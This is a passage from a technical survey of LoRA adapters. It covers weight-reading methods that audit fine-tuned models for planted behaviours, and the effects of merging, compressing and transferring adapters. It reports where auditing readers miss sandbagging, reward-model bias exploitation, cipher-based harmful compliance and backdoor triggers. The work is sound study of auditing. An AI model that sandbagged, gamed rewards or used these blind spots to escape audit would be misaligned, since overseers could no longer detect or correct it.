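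Other tests show what the reader tends to miss. Nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The reader's top five guesses included this compliance 57.8% of the time, but the reader never mentioned the cipher. Another model, like the one that rank truncation failed on, had 52 reward-model biases. The reader reported 16 of them, while the model without a reader reported two. The reader never reported the underlying aim of getting high reward scores.

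The team also tried two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute, which ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably. The reader described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers about these models, but also in 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The second figure serves as a wrong-adapter control and suggests that almost half of the reports would have appeared even if the models didn't sandbag.

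The reader often falsely reports one of the behaviours it was trained to describe when a model has none of them, especially when that model is the unmodified base. Its answers also depend on the mix of training examples. Adding 100 models that play harmless experts to its training set lowered the rate of correct reports on AuditBench's misaligned models from 40.5% to 25.6%. The audited models were the same, so the drop came from what the reader had learned.

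The reader seems to draw on information that is already easy for the model to express. On Qwen3-14B, replacing the whole reader with one fixed vector, added to the activations at a single layer, still made correct reports 2.38 times as common as with no reader. One fixed vector can't decode thousands of different weight changes, so the fine-tuned model must do most of the decoding itself. Larger models do this better. With a full reader, the success rate on new behaviours from familiar categories rose from 37.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 77.3% for a 14-billion-parameter one, while without a reader it stayed below 10%.

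More varied training data helped less on unfamiliar behaviours. For Qwen3-14B, the rate of correct answers on AuditBench rose from 1.9% with one training category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

Part of the difficulty is that readers memorise their training adapters. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, trained a reader on 520 of Shenoy and colleagues' adapters and found that its performance on AuditBench peaked after about 300 steps, when it had seen each adapter around 18 times. They made new training examples by merging pairs of adapters and asking the reader to describe both behaviours. When merged adapters made up three-quarters of the examples, the rate of correct answers rose by 4.7 points, from about 15% to 20%. Randomly rescaling single adapters did not raise the peak, so the gain seems to come from the merging itself. In the hardest quarter of AuditBench, the gain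 was only 0.4 points.

### Side effects that nobody planted

In all of these experiments, researchers chose a behaviour, trained it in and asked the reader to name it. Accidental changes are harder to test because no one knows the right answer in advance. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 adapters made for many purposes from Hugging Face and tested them on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. They compared each adapted model with its base to see whether it had become safer, riskier or neither in each category. The reader had to report this without seeing any of the models' responses.

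They also redesigned the reader as a Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA), which receives the frozen layer's output and the studied adapter's output as separate inputs, so it can compare them directly. An ordinary introspection adapter calculates its output from the layer's input, and the model then adds this to the studied adapter's output.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers among the three options, first for Qwen3-14B and then for Gemma3-12B. The probe is a classifier trained on the same model's activations.

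| Method | New adapters | New categories | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 64.6, 53.7 | 43.7, 45.0 | 48.4, 51.0 |
| Probe | 66.4, 50.9 | 64.8, 64.7 | 45.0, 47.1 |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 71.6, 52.7 | 62.1, 60.9 | 47.0, 43.6 |
| DAIA | 72.6, 60.6 | 66.9, 61.2 | 56.3, 51.9 |

The first row matters because 50% accuracy on a three-way question looks good without it. When both the adapter and the category were new, the ordinary reader did worse than always giving the most common label. DAIA beat that baseline by eight points on Qwen but by less than one on Gemma. On Gemma, it also scored only 26.3 on a measure that weights the three labels equally, against 22.5 for a constant answer, so it probably gave the most common label most of the time.

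Yoshida and colleagues accept that, given the probe's results, trained readers have no clear practical advantage in this task. But a probe can't write a report, and the readers' free-form reports were much better than those of models without a reader. They didn't test how well a report written for one adapter would score for another. Many of these models still refuse most harmful requests, so a generic report could match several of them fairly well.

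### A separate model that reads the weights

*LoRAcles* (De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes readers of the second kind. A LoRAcle is a fine-tuned language model that takes a LoRA's weights as input and answers questions about that LoRA. Planting a known behaviour in thousands of models is laborious, so the team devised a self-supervised method. They train each LoRA on a few documents from ordinary pretraining data, then train the LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents. One training example pairs a text about cleaning fish tanks with another about cloud computing, and the LoRAcle has to list what the model was trained on.

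The team trained LoRAcles for Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B. Performance improved smoothly as the training set grew to 100,000 LoRAs, though the team thinks the method may need changes to go further. *LoRAcles* reports the best results so far on AuditBench, even though the readers trained only on documents. It also reports the first non-trivial success at describing meaningful backdoor triggers, as opposed to arbitrary codes. However, LoRAcles often hallucinate, and they report only the most prominent changes, which limits their use on adapters that changed many things.

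The model card for one version, *LoRAcle*, shows how a language model can take weights as input. This version is for a Qwen coding model with 30 billion weights and 48 layers:

1. In each layer, take seven kinds of adapted matrix. For those that take the residual stream as input, find the 16 strongest read directions, and for those that write to it, the 16 strongest write directions.
2. This gives 16 × 48 × 7 = 5,376 directions, each as long as one of the model's own activations.
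3. Put 5,376 placeholder tokens in the prompt, grouped from strongest to weakest.
4. After an early layer, add one direction to each placeholder's activation, rescaled to the same length as that activation.
5. Ask a question in ordinary words after the placeholders.

Rescaling removes the strength of each direction and keeps only the order. The reader's input also leaves out which read direction leads to which write direction. For example, a feed-forward layer might respond to "Ann" by writing "Bob" and to "Uma" by writing "Vic", but the reader receives one list of the names the layer reads and another of the names it writes. This may be one reason why, as the model card notes, the reader usually gets the subject right but can attach a fact to the wrong name.

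The card includes a wrong-adapter control on 181 new adapters. The loss on the correct answer was 1.80 nats per token with the adapter's own directions, 2.49 with random ones and 2.68 with another adapter's (lower is better). The right directions therefore roughly double the probability of each token in the answer compared with random ones, since e^0.69 is about 2. Another adapter's directions gave a higher loss than random ones because the reader confidently described the other adapter's subject.

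Both designs described so far work only if the base model is known. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to find faults in a network from its raw weights, without a base model for comparison. They trained it only on harmless faults, such as inactive units, yet it ranked a backdoored network as more suspect than a clean one 81% of the time across four kinds of backdoor. But these networks have about 2,000 weights each, and feeding in every weight becomes impractical beyond a few million.

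### Turning an adapter back into a document

A correct description can still omit most of what an adapter contains. *From LoRA to Language* (Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding task, in which the reader must reconstruct the document an adapter was made from and is scored on completeness. These are skill documents, which give instructions of a few hundred to a few thousand words for a class of tasks, such as reviewing code.

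They score an attempt by how much of a fixed list of the original's key instructions it covers. A judge model gives one point for an instruction stated in full and half a point for one stated in part. A text that fully states three of ten instructions and partly states two more gets 40%.

Most of the main experiments used adapters generated by a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another. It takes a skill document and produces a rank-8 LoRA for Qwen3-8B in one step. Adapters for different skills were surprisingly similar, with an average pairwise cosine of 0.878 across 20 of them. Subtracting the average adapter left only 11.6% of the total squared size to distinguish one skill from another. This percentage is not independent evidence, because it follows from the average cosine when the 20 vectors have equal length ((1 − 0.878) × 19/20 = 0.116).

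One network produced all of these adapters, so the large part they share may come from the network itself. It could also encode something the documents have in common, such as their layout. Either way, it is weak evidence about ordinary LoRAs. The adapters that Cao and colleagues trained separately had typical cosines below 0.1.

The shared part makes the wrong-adapter control more important, because a reader could learn a lot about skill documents in general from any of these adapters. Subtracting the shared part also made the weights easier to read. When the team translated the write directions into words, 40% of an adapter's top 40 words appeared in its own document before the subtraction and 73% after it, compared with 11% in other documents.

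The team compared several readers on 37 test skills.

| Reader | Coverage, right adapter | Coverage, wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the most similar training document | 26.9% | – |
| Write from keywords found in the weights | 16.1% | 3.3% |
| Write from keywords and 30 retrieved instructions | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| The same text plus a learned encoding of all the weights | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Run the adapter, with keywords and instructions | 43.7% | 1.3% |
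| Run the adapter, with no other text | 38.7% | 1.5% |

The last column shows that swapping in another adapter's encoding made no difference. The writer must have relied entirely on the keywords and instructions, which still came from the right adapter. Without that column, the learned encoding would seem to be the best way to use the weights alone.

The last two rows show results for the team's Executing Writer. Like DIT, it adds a trained adapter to the adapted model, and then asks that model to write the document. With the wrong adapter it scored almost zero, even when it received the correct keywords and instructions, so its output depends on the adapter. But its documents were not reliable, since the original documents didn't support 39% of their content. A second judge gave much higher scores (61.5% and 59.7%), so the ranking of the methods is more certain than the percentages.

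Copying a similar document looks competitive partly because seven of the test skills have near-copies in the training data. On the other 30 skills, copying scored 15.3%, while the Executing Writer still scored 37–40%.

To measure how much each reader uses the adapter, the team calculated what they call the adapter gap. For a document s with |s| tokens, this is the average of

[log p(s | right adapter) − log p(s | wrong adapter)] / |s|

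Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. The learned encoding of the full adapter gave about one bit per 1,000 tokens, and none of its five variants gave more than nine. Naming one of the 11,000 training skills takes 13.4 bits. Keywords and retrieved instructions gave about 180 bits, and the Executing Writer gave about 5,200. Part of the 5,200 reflects how badly a wrong adapter misleads the writer, and the gain compared with no adapter was about 2,000 bits.

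A separate network matched all 37 adapters to the right document among 237 candidates without running them, so the weights do contain the missing information. But recognising a document is much easier than writing one. A reader that sees only the raw weights has to learn from a few thousand examples how the base model would use them. Running the adapter avoids this problem because the base model applies the weights directly. LoRAcles trained on up to ten times as many adapters, so the weak result here may not hold for weight readers in general.

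### Adapters trained only on behaviour

The hypernetwork was originally trained to store documents, which helps the reader. The team also trained LoRAs to recite a document word for word after a trigger. From rank-64 LoRAs of this kind, the Executing Writer recovered 90–93% of the prose instructions of 41 skills from an outside benchmark. Giving the base model the recovered documents produced 85–91% of the improvement that the originals gave. Recovering these documents is closer to extracting stored text than to interpreting a change in behaviour.

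Most shared adapters were never trained to describe themselves. To simulate this case, the team had the base model answer requests with a skill document in its prompt, then trained a LoRA to give the same answers without the document. These adapters had learned the skill, since attaching one restored 47–58% of the original document's benefit. But the Executing Writer recovered only 1–2% of the prose instructions, and the documents it wrote gave no benefit.

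The wrong-adapter control scored 8.3% here, higher than the right adapter. These documents share a lot of standard text, so a fluent document about the wrong skill still scores above zero. Without this control, a score of 8% might suggest that the reader had recovered a little of the skill.

The writer had trained only on adapters that store their documents, which partly explains its failure. A version trained on 45 behavioural adapters for a smaller model did respond to the adapter, but it memorised its training set and recovered only about 7%. Shenoy and colleagues' readers do describe behaviours learned from examples alone, usually in a sentence or two, so the difficulty seems to be recovering the full set of instructions.

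### An agent that compares the two models

For behavioural adapters, Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues tried a reader that needs no training. A Claude model runs the base and adapted models on the same tasks, notes where they act differently, and writes a skill document. The main test was ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a shelf. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B succeeded with different kinds of help.

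| Help given to the base model | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 25.4% |
| The LoRA itself | 81.3% |
| Document by an agent that studied the LoRA | 58.1% |
| Document by an agent that studied the wrong LoRA | 52.1% |
| Document by an agent that studied ten expert games | 58.8% |
| Document revised over five rounds using game results, with the LoRA | 65.3% |
| The same, without any LoRA | 67.3% |

The first document recovered 58% of the LoRA's benefit, but an agent studying the wrong LoRA did nearly as well, and with feedback from the games, the LoRA added nothing. The documents are therefore poor evidence of what the LoRA contains, since a capable writer can work out how to do a task like heating a mug without inspecting an adapter. They are still useful, and one of them raised a Llama model that can't load the LoRA from 5% to 55%.

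Using the right adapter mattered when the behaviour it had learned was arbitrary. One adapter had learned to convert software settings using conventions that nobody could guess, such as a fixed project name. Documents based on that adapter led to exactly the right output 21% of the time, while documents based on the wrong adapter never did. For sorting support tickets by an invented rule, the scores were 87% with the right adapter and 65% with the wrong one.

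The team then trained two ALFWorld LoRAs, each with a different pointless habit, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agent's documents stated the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions and the wrong one in none. Qwen rarely followed these instructions. Even when a document stated the habit outright, Qwen performed it in only 3% of games for one habit and 19% for the other. Judging the reader by the base model's behavior would therefore have missed most of its successes.

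Translating the weight changes into words did not isolate the habits, because the same command words also ranked first for an ordinary ALFWorld LoRA. Differences between the adapted and base models' activations were more specific. The team subtracted what the three ALFWorld LoRAs had in common. In one layer, "inventory" then ranked first for the LoRA with that habit and 447th or lower for the other two, but the team chose that layer after seeing the results.

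## What changes as models and libraries grow?

Most merging experiments so far combined a dozen modules or fewer, on models with at most 8 billion weights. Developers now use larger base models, collect more modules and train them on more data. They also replace their base models, which can leave a whole library without a model to run on.

### Larger base models

In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) merged up to eight fully fine-tuned copies of PaLM-2, a Google language model, at four sizes from 1 to 64 billion weights. Each copy had learned one kind of task, such as summarising or judging sentiment. They scored each merged model relative to the separate copies, so a score of 1 means the merged model did as well as the separate copies.

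With 8-billion-parameter models, merging eight copies instead of two lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.39. When the copies came from a version of PaLM-2 that could already follow instructions, the score fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. Larger models generally scored higher, and the merged instruction-following models with 64 billion parameters scored close to the separate copies. At 64 billion parameters, plain averaging did about as well as task arithmetic, TIES or DARE with TIES.

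The team suggests that better base models have better disentangled weights, but they didn't measure disentanglement. A simpler explanation is that a relative score also counts what the base model could already do. Suppose the base model gets 80% on a task and the fine-tuned copy gets 90%. A merge that erased everything the copy had learned would still score 80/90, or 0.89. If the base model got only 30%, the same merge would score 0.33. Stronger base models could therefore seem easier to merge even if their modules interfered just as much.

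Measuring how much of a module's improvement survives merging is more informative. In *SimMerge*, Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) took a similar measurement with specialised versions of Command-A, a language model from Cohere. They measured how much of the gap between an off-topic model and the specialist the merged model closed. The best fixed merging method closed 41.8% of the gap, while a trained selector that chose a method for each merge closed 65.0%. The selector also reduced the loss of specialist skill at 111 billion weights, so the choice of method can still matter in very large models.

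Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured lower disentanglement error in larger CLIP models, which is still the most direct evidence that larger models separate tasks better. But size alone doesn't make modules composable in the stronger sense, since separate spouse and home adapters failed on Chen and colleagues' two-step questions even at 70 billion weights.

### What a scaling law for merging predicts

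Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to 10,866 merged models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Their nine modules covered five areas of mathematics, three sciences and coding. For a base model with N weights and k merged modules, the average loss is close to

L∞(N) + A(N)/(k + b)

L∞ is the loss that merging approaches as k grows, A sets how much there is to gain by adding modules, and b is a small correction. The 1/k shape follows from averaging:

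1. Merging k modules with equal weights changes the base model by the average of their updates.
2. If the modules are a random selection, this average has the same expected value μ for every k, but its variance around μ shrinks as 1/k.
3. Where the loss curves upwards, variance raises the expected loss. The cost is about Tr(HΣ)/(2k), where H describes the curvature of the loss and Σ the variation among updates.

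As the number of merged modules, k, grows, the merged model approaches the base model plus μ, the part the modules share, and what is specific to each module shrinks to 1/k of its original strength. The predicted gain therefore comes from averaging away the modules' differences, which is almost the opposite of preserving separate skills. The shared part could include style as well as knowledge, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions in the training data.

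This may also help explain a finding about PaLM-2. When Yadav and colleagues merged more than six instruction-following copies of it, each with at least 24 billion weights, the merged model did better on unfamiliar tasks than a model trained jointly on all the copies' data. They suggest that averaging removed noise.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to merge, meaning that they have a lower loss with the same number of modules and need fewer modules to bring the loss close to its limit. With nine modules, the average loss was 0.739 for the smallest model and 0.430 for the model with 32 billion weights. But larger models predict text better even without merging, so this drop is weak evidence of how well the modules combine.

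Few modules were needed at any model size, and six of the nine usually gave 90% of the total improvement. At 32 billion weights, the four merging methods ended within about 2% of one another. Scores on practical tasks were noisier and levelled off sooner, after about three modules.

Even the results for a single subject average over every possible set of k modules, including sets that lack that subject's module, so they don't measure whether the module keeps its skill. A direct test would keep the algebra module in every merge, add the others one at a time and track the loss on algebra.

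### More training per module

Thinking Machines trained LoRAs with ranks from 1 to 512. The low-rank ones learned as fast as full fine-tuning at first, then slowed down, apparently because they ran out of capacity. The lower the rank, the sooner they slowed down.

The company's article gives two figures for roughly estimating that capacity. Networks in earlier experiments stored up to about 2 bits per weight, and memorising typical training text takes about 1 bit per token. A rank-1 LoRA on every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights, so it could memorise roughly 6 million tokens, and a rank-16 LoRA could memorise roughly 100 million. Learning a general skill should take less capacity than memorising every example.

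*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. One setting used about 20 billion tokens of raw text, which by this estimate is several times what even a rank-512 LoRA could memorise. Thinking Machines cites the study to support the view that LoRA falls behind on such large datasets.

Reinforcement learning needs far less capacity. In the common version that Thinking Machines studied, the model gets one reward for a whole answer, and that reward carries about 1 bit of information. One of the company's runs used 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, so its rewards carried about 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 LoRA has almost ten times that many weights, which explains how it could match full fine-tuning.

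Developers using reinforcement learning may be able to use rank-1 adapters without losing performance, unlike developers with large supervised datasets. This is encouraging for interpretability, because rank-1 adapters have well-defined read and write directions. Each direction may still serve several purposes, as in the rank-1 adapter trained on risky financial advice.

The choice of layers involves another trade-off, because the layers that are best for learning may also be the most prone to interference. Adapters on the attention matrices alone learned less well than adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone, even with about as many weights (0.25 against 0.24 billion). But in Cao and colleagues' experiment, adapters for different subjects overlapped most in the feed-forward matrices.

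Longer training also changes how well modules combine. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained rank-16 adapters for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety on three small Qwen models. They saved each adapter at several points in training, from 0.25 to 5 times the length that gave the lowest loss on held-out data from its own task.

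With plain averaging, training adapters for five times the best length lowered the merged models' accuracy by 14 to 23 points on the four ordinary tasks. With TIES, merges of overtrained adapters scored 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than merges of adapters trained for the best length. The version of a module that works best alone may therefore not be the best one to merge. An earlier study of smaller CLIP and T5 models found that overtraining also hurt merges made with TIES, and Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that the higher LoRA rank in their own experiments may explain the difference.

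The table shows how often the merged 4-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests.

| Merging method | Quarter of best length | Best length | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 24.0% | 25.5% | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 49.0% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 44.0% |
| TIES | 51.5% | 53.5% | 68.5% | 64.0% |
| DARE with TIES | 50.0% | 53.5% | 60.0% | 61.5% |

In the last column, the refusal rate for the same five adapters ranged from 6% to 64%, depending on how the team merged them. Much of this difference probably comes from the size of the weight change rather than from resolving conflicts between adapters. Averaging and task arithmetic move the weights in the same direction and differ only in how far, yet their refusal rates were 6% and 44%. Longer training also didn't consistently help. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate with TIES fell from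 36.0% at the best training length to 16.5% at three times that length.

### Storing a thousand modules in shared directions

A server with thousands of LoRAs usually can't keep them all in its GPU's memory. Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Compress then Serve*, reduce the space they need by making modules share directions. They approximate the update of module i to a given matrix as

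ΔWᵢ ≈ UΣᵢVᵀ

All the modules share the r columns of V, which are read directions, and the r columns of U, which are write directions. Each module stores only Σᵢ, an r-by-r table that sets how strongly each read direction drives each write direction. For a 4096-by-4096 matrix, an ordinary rank-16 LoRA stores 131,072 numbers, while Σᵢ with r = 16 stores 256.

The team trained 1,000 LoRAs for Mistral 7B on different language tasks. A single shared basis worked for up to about 100 of them. For larger collections, the team grouped the LoRAs into clusters, each with its own basis. With 25 clusters and a rank of 15, a thousand LoRAs take up about a fortieth of their original space. Serving more than a thousand compressed LoRAs was 1.6 times as fast as serving the originals.

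The compressed modules kept at least 99% of their performance on the test tasks even when the error in reconstructing the original weights was close to 60%, and some improved. Much of an adapter file is therefore unnecessary for its own task. We can't tell from these tests whether compression also preserves rare behaviours, such as a response to a hidden trigger.

The real LoRAs were easier to compress than random ones, so they have structure in common. If 1,000 modules of equal size were perpendicular to one another, a single shared basis with r = 16 could keep at most 16²/1000, or about 26%, of their total squared size.

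But modules can share all their directions and still do different things. Suppose there are two read directions, v₁ and v₂, and two write directions, u₁ and u₂:

ΔW₁ = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ

ΔW₂ = u₂v₁ᵀ + u₁v₂ᵀ

Both modules respond to the input direction v₁, but the first writes u₁ and the second writes u₂. If u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular, the two updates have a cosine of zero. With 16 perpendicular input directions and 16 perpendicular output directions, there is room for 256 mutually perpendicular updates. Modules can therefore look unrelated when compared as whole vectors and still fit into a small shared space.

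Modules like these would be hard to merge because they respond to the same inputs. They would also look identical to a reader such as LoRAcle, which receives their read and write directions but not the links between them.

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) go further in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, proposing that networks with the same architecture generally converge on a shared set of directions in their weights. They analysed 500 LoRAs from the same Mistral collection and found that 16 or fewer directions per layer captured most of the variation. Adapters rebuilt from these directions worked well, even for tasks left out of the analysis, while adapters rebuilt from the remaining directions did much worse.

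Part of the overlap could come from how the adapters were initialised. The A and B matrices were analysed separately, and if the adapters all started from the same random A, their A matrices would resemble one another whatever the tasks were. This wouldn't directly explain the shared directions in B, which starts at zero. Comparing adapters trained from different random seeds would show how much of the overlap comes from the tasks.

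Kaushik and colleagues also used directions from existing image models to learn new tasks, training only about 10,000 coefficients instead of 86 million weights. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a test with 100 kinds of object, was 90.1%, compared with 92.8% for full training. Accuracy on identifying flowers was also 90.1%, but full training reached 98.8%, so some tasks evidently need directions that the existing models lack.

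Sharing a basis might also let skills leak from one module to another. Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues tested whether an adapter gets better at a second task when it is compressed together with that task's adapter, and found no improvement. This preliminary test wouldn't detect a harmful side effect that left the score on the second task unchanged.

### More combinations than anyone can test

Modules that look harmless alone may be harmful together, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the library. A library of 100 modules contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, while a library of 1,000 contains 499,500 pairs. At one hour per pair, testing every pair in the smaller library would take almost seven months.

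A set of modules can also produce many different models. Bolton and colleagues point out that merging k models one after another allows k! orders, and choosing among three methods at each step multiplies this by 3^(k−1). For four models, that gives 24 × 27 = 648 possible merges, even with the strengths fixed.

The order in which models are merged matters partly because it changes how much each one contributes. If each step averages the latest result equally with the next model, four models end up with weights of 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Averaging all four at once gives them equal weights.

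Wang and colleagues could predict the whole loss curve for merges of up to nine modules from merges of one, two and four. This helps a developer decide when to stop adding modules but is little help with safety testing, because their formula predicts the average loss over many combinations and an auditor needs to find the worst combination.

### When the base model is replaced

A LoRA changes specific weights in one model, and weights in the same positions may do something else in its successor, partly because the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. Song and Zheng count (n!)^L equivalent arrangements for a network with L hidden layers of n units each. Fine-tuned copies of one model normally keep the same arrangement, but nothing makes separately pretrained models share one.

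In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) tested how specific adapters are to their base models. They took seven CLIP models with the same architecture but different pretraining, and trained a separate LoRA on each model for each of eight image tasks. For each task, they added the seven LoRAs together and attached the sum to each model.

| What the team attached | Average accuracy |
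|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.85% |
| The LoRA trained on that model | 90.34% |
| The sum of all seven LoRAs | 90.06% |
| The sum of the other six LoRAs | 59.91% |
| One LoRA trained on all seven models together | 89.34% |

Each model behaved almost as if only its own LoRA were present, with no help and little harm from the other six. This lets a developer distribute one file for all seven models, although the summed update can have a rank of 112 instead of 16. A new model would still gain almost nothing from LoRAs trained on the old ones, so summing them doesn't make an old library usable on a new model. The last row shows that a single LoRA can work on several models if it is trained on all of them, but the team didn't test that LoRA on a model outside the seven.

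Watanabe and colleagues suggest that each model responds only to certain directions in weight space. They warn that the weak effects of foreign adapters may add up as the number of models grows. They tested only image classifiers, with LoRAs on the query and value matrices.

The same study also compared the weight updates. LoRAs trained for the same task on different models had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.00134, compared with about 0.0002 for random vectors of that size. LoRAs trained for the same task on the same model, but with different random seeds, had a cosine similarity of 0.424. This figure is well below 1, and the reason can't be that different B and A matrices can give the same update, because the study compared the full updates BA.

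Suppose each update consists of a part common to all seeds and a perpendicular part specific to one seed. If the updates are equally long, a cosine of 0.424 means that the common part makes up about 42% of the squared length, so more than half of what an auditor sees would depend on the seed. Some of this may be content that LoRA compression can discard without harm. Two adapters can therefore hold much the same skill even if their weights don't match closely.

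Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, try to reuse old adapters on a related base model. They move LoRAs from Qwen2.5-7B, which handles text, to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also handles images:

1. Run the same text through both models and record the inputs that each adapted matrix receives.
2. Use regression to find a matrix T that converts the new model's inputs into approximately those of the old one.
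3. For a new task, choose the old LoRA whose description fits best, and put T in front of its A matrix so that the LoRA receives familiar inputs.
4. Train A and B on examples of the new task, keeping T fixed.
5. Multiply T into A and save the result as an ordinary LoRA for the new model.

On ten text tasks, this gave an average accuracy of 83.3%, compared with 82.2% for training a new LoRA from scratch. Accuracy was 4.6 points higher on one task and about one point lower on another. The old LoRAs kept their own ranks and scaling factors, so the two groups of adapters differed in more than their starting weights. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of T either. Training the old LoRAs on the new model without T would show whether the conversion helps.

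Dinh and colleagues use the old LoRA as a starting point for training and don't expect it to work unchanged. Their method needs labelled examples of the new task, and training on them can change what the LoRA does. A developer who had tested the old LoRA for side effects would have to test the new one too.

Two methods aim to carry the original skill over to a new model. LoRA-X restricts an adapter during training so that it can later be projected onto a compatible model, so it doesn't help with adapters that already exist. Trans-LoRA uses the old model and its adapter to train a new adapter on synthetic examples. This transfers the behaviour but not the old weights, so any description of the old adapter's directions would have to be worked out again for the new one.
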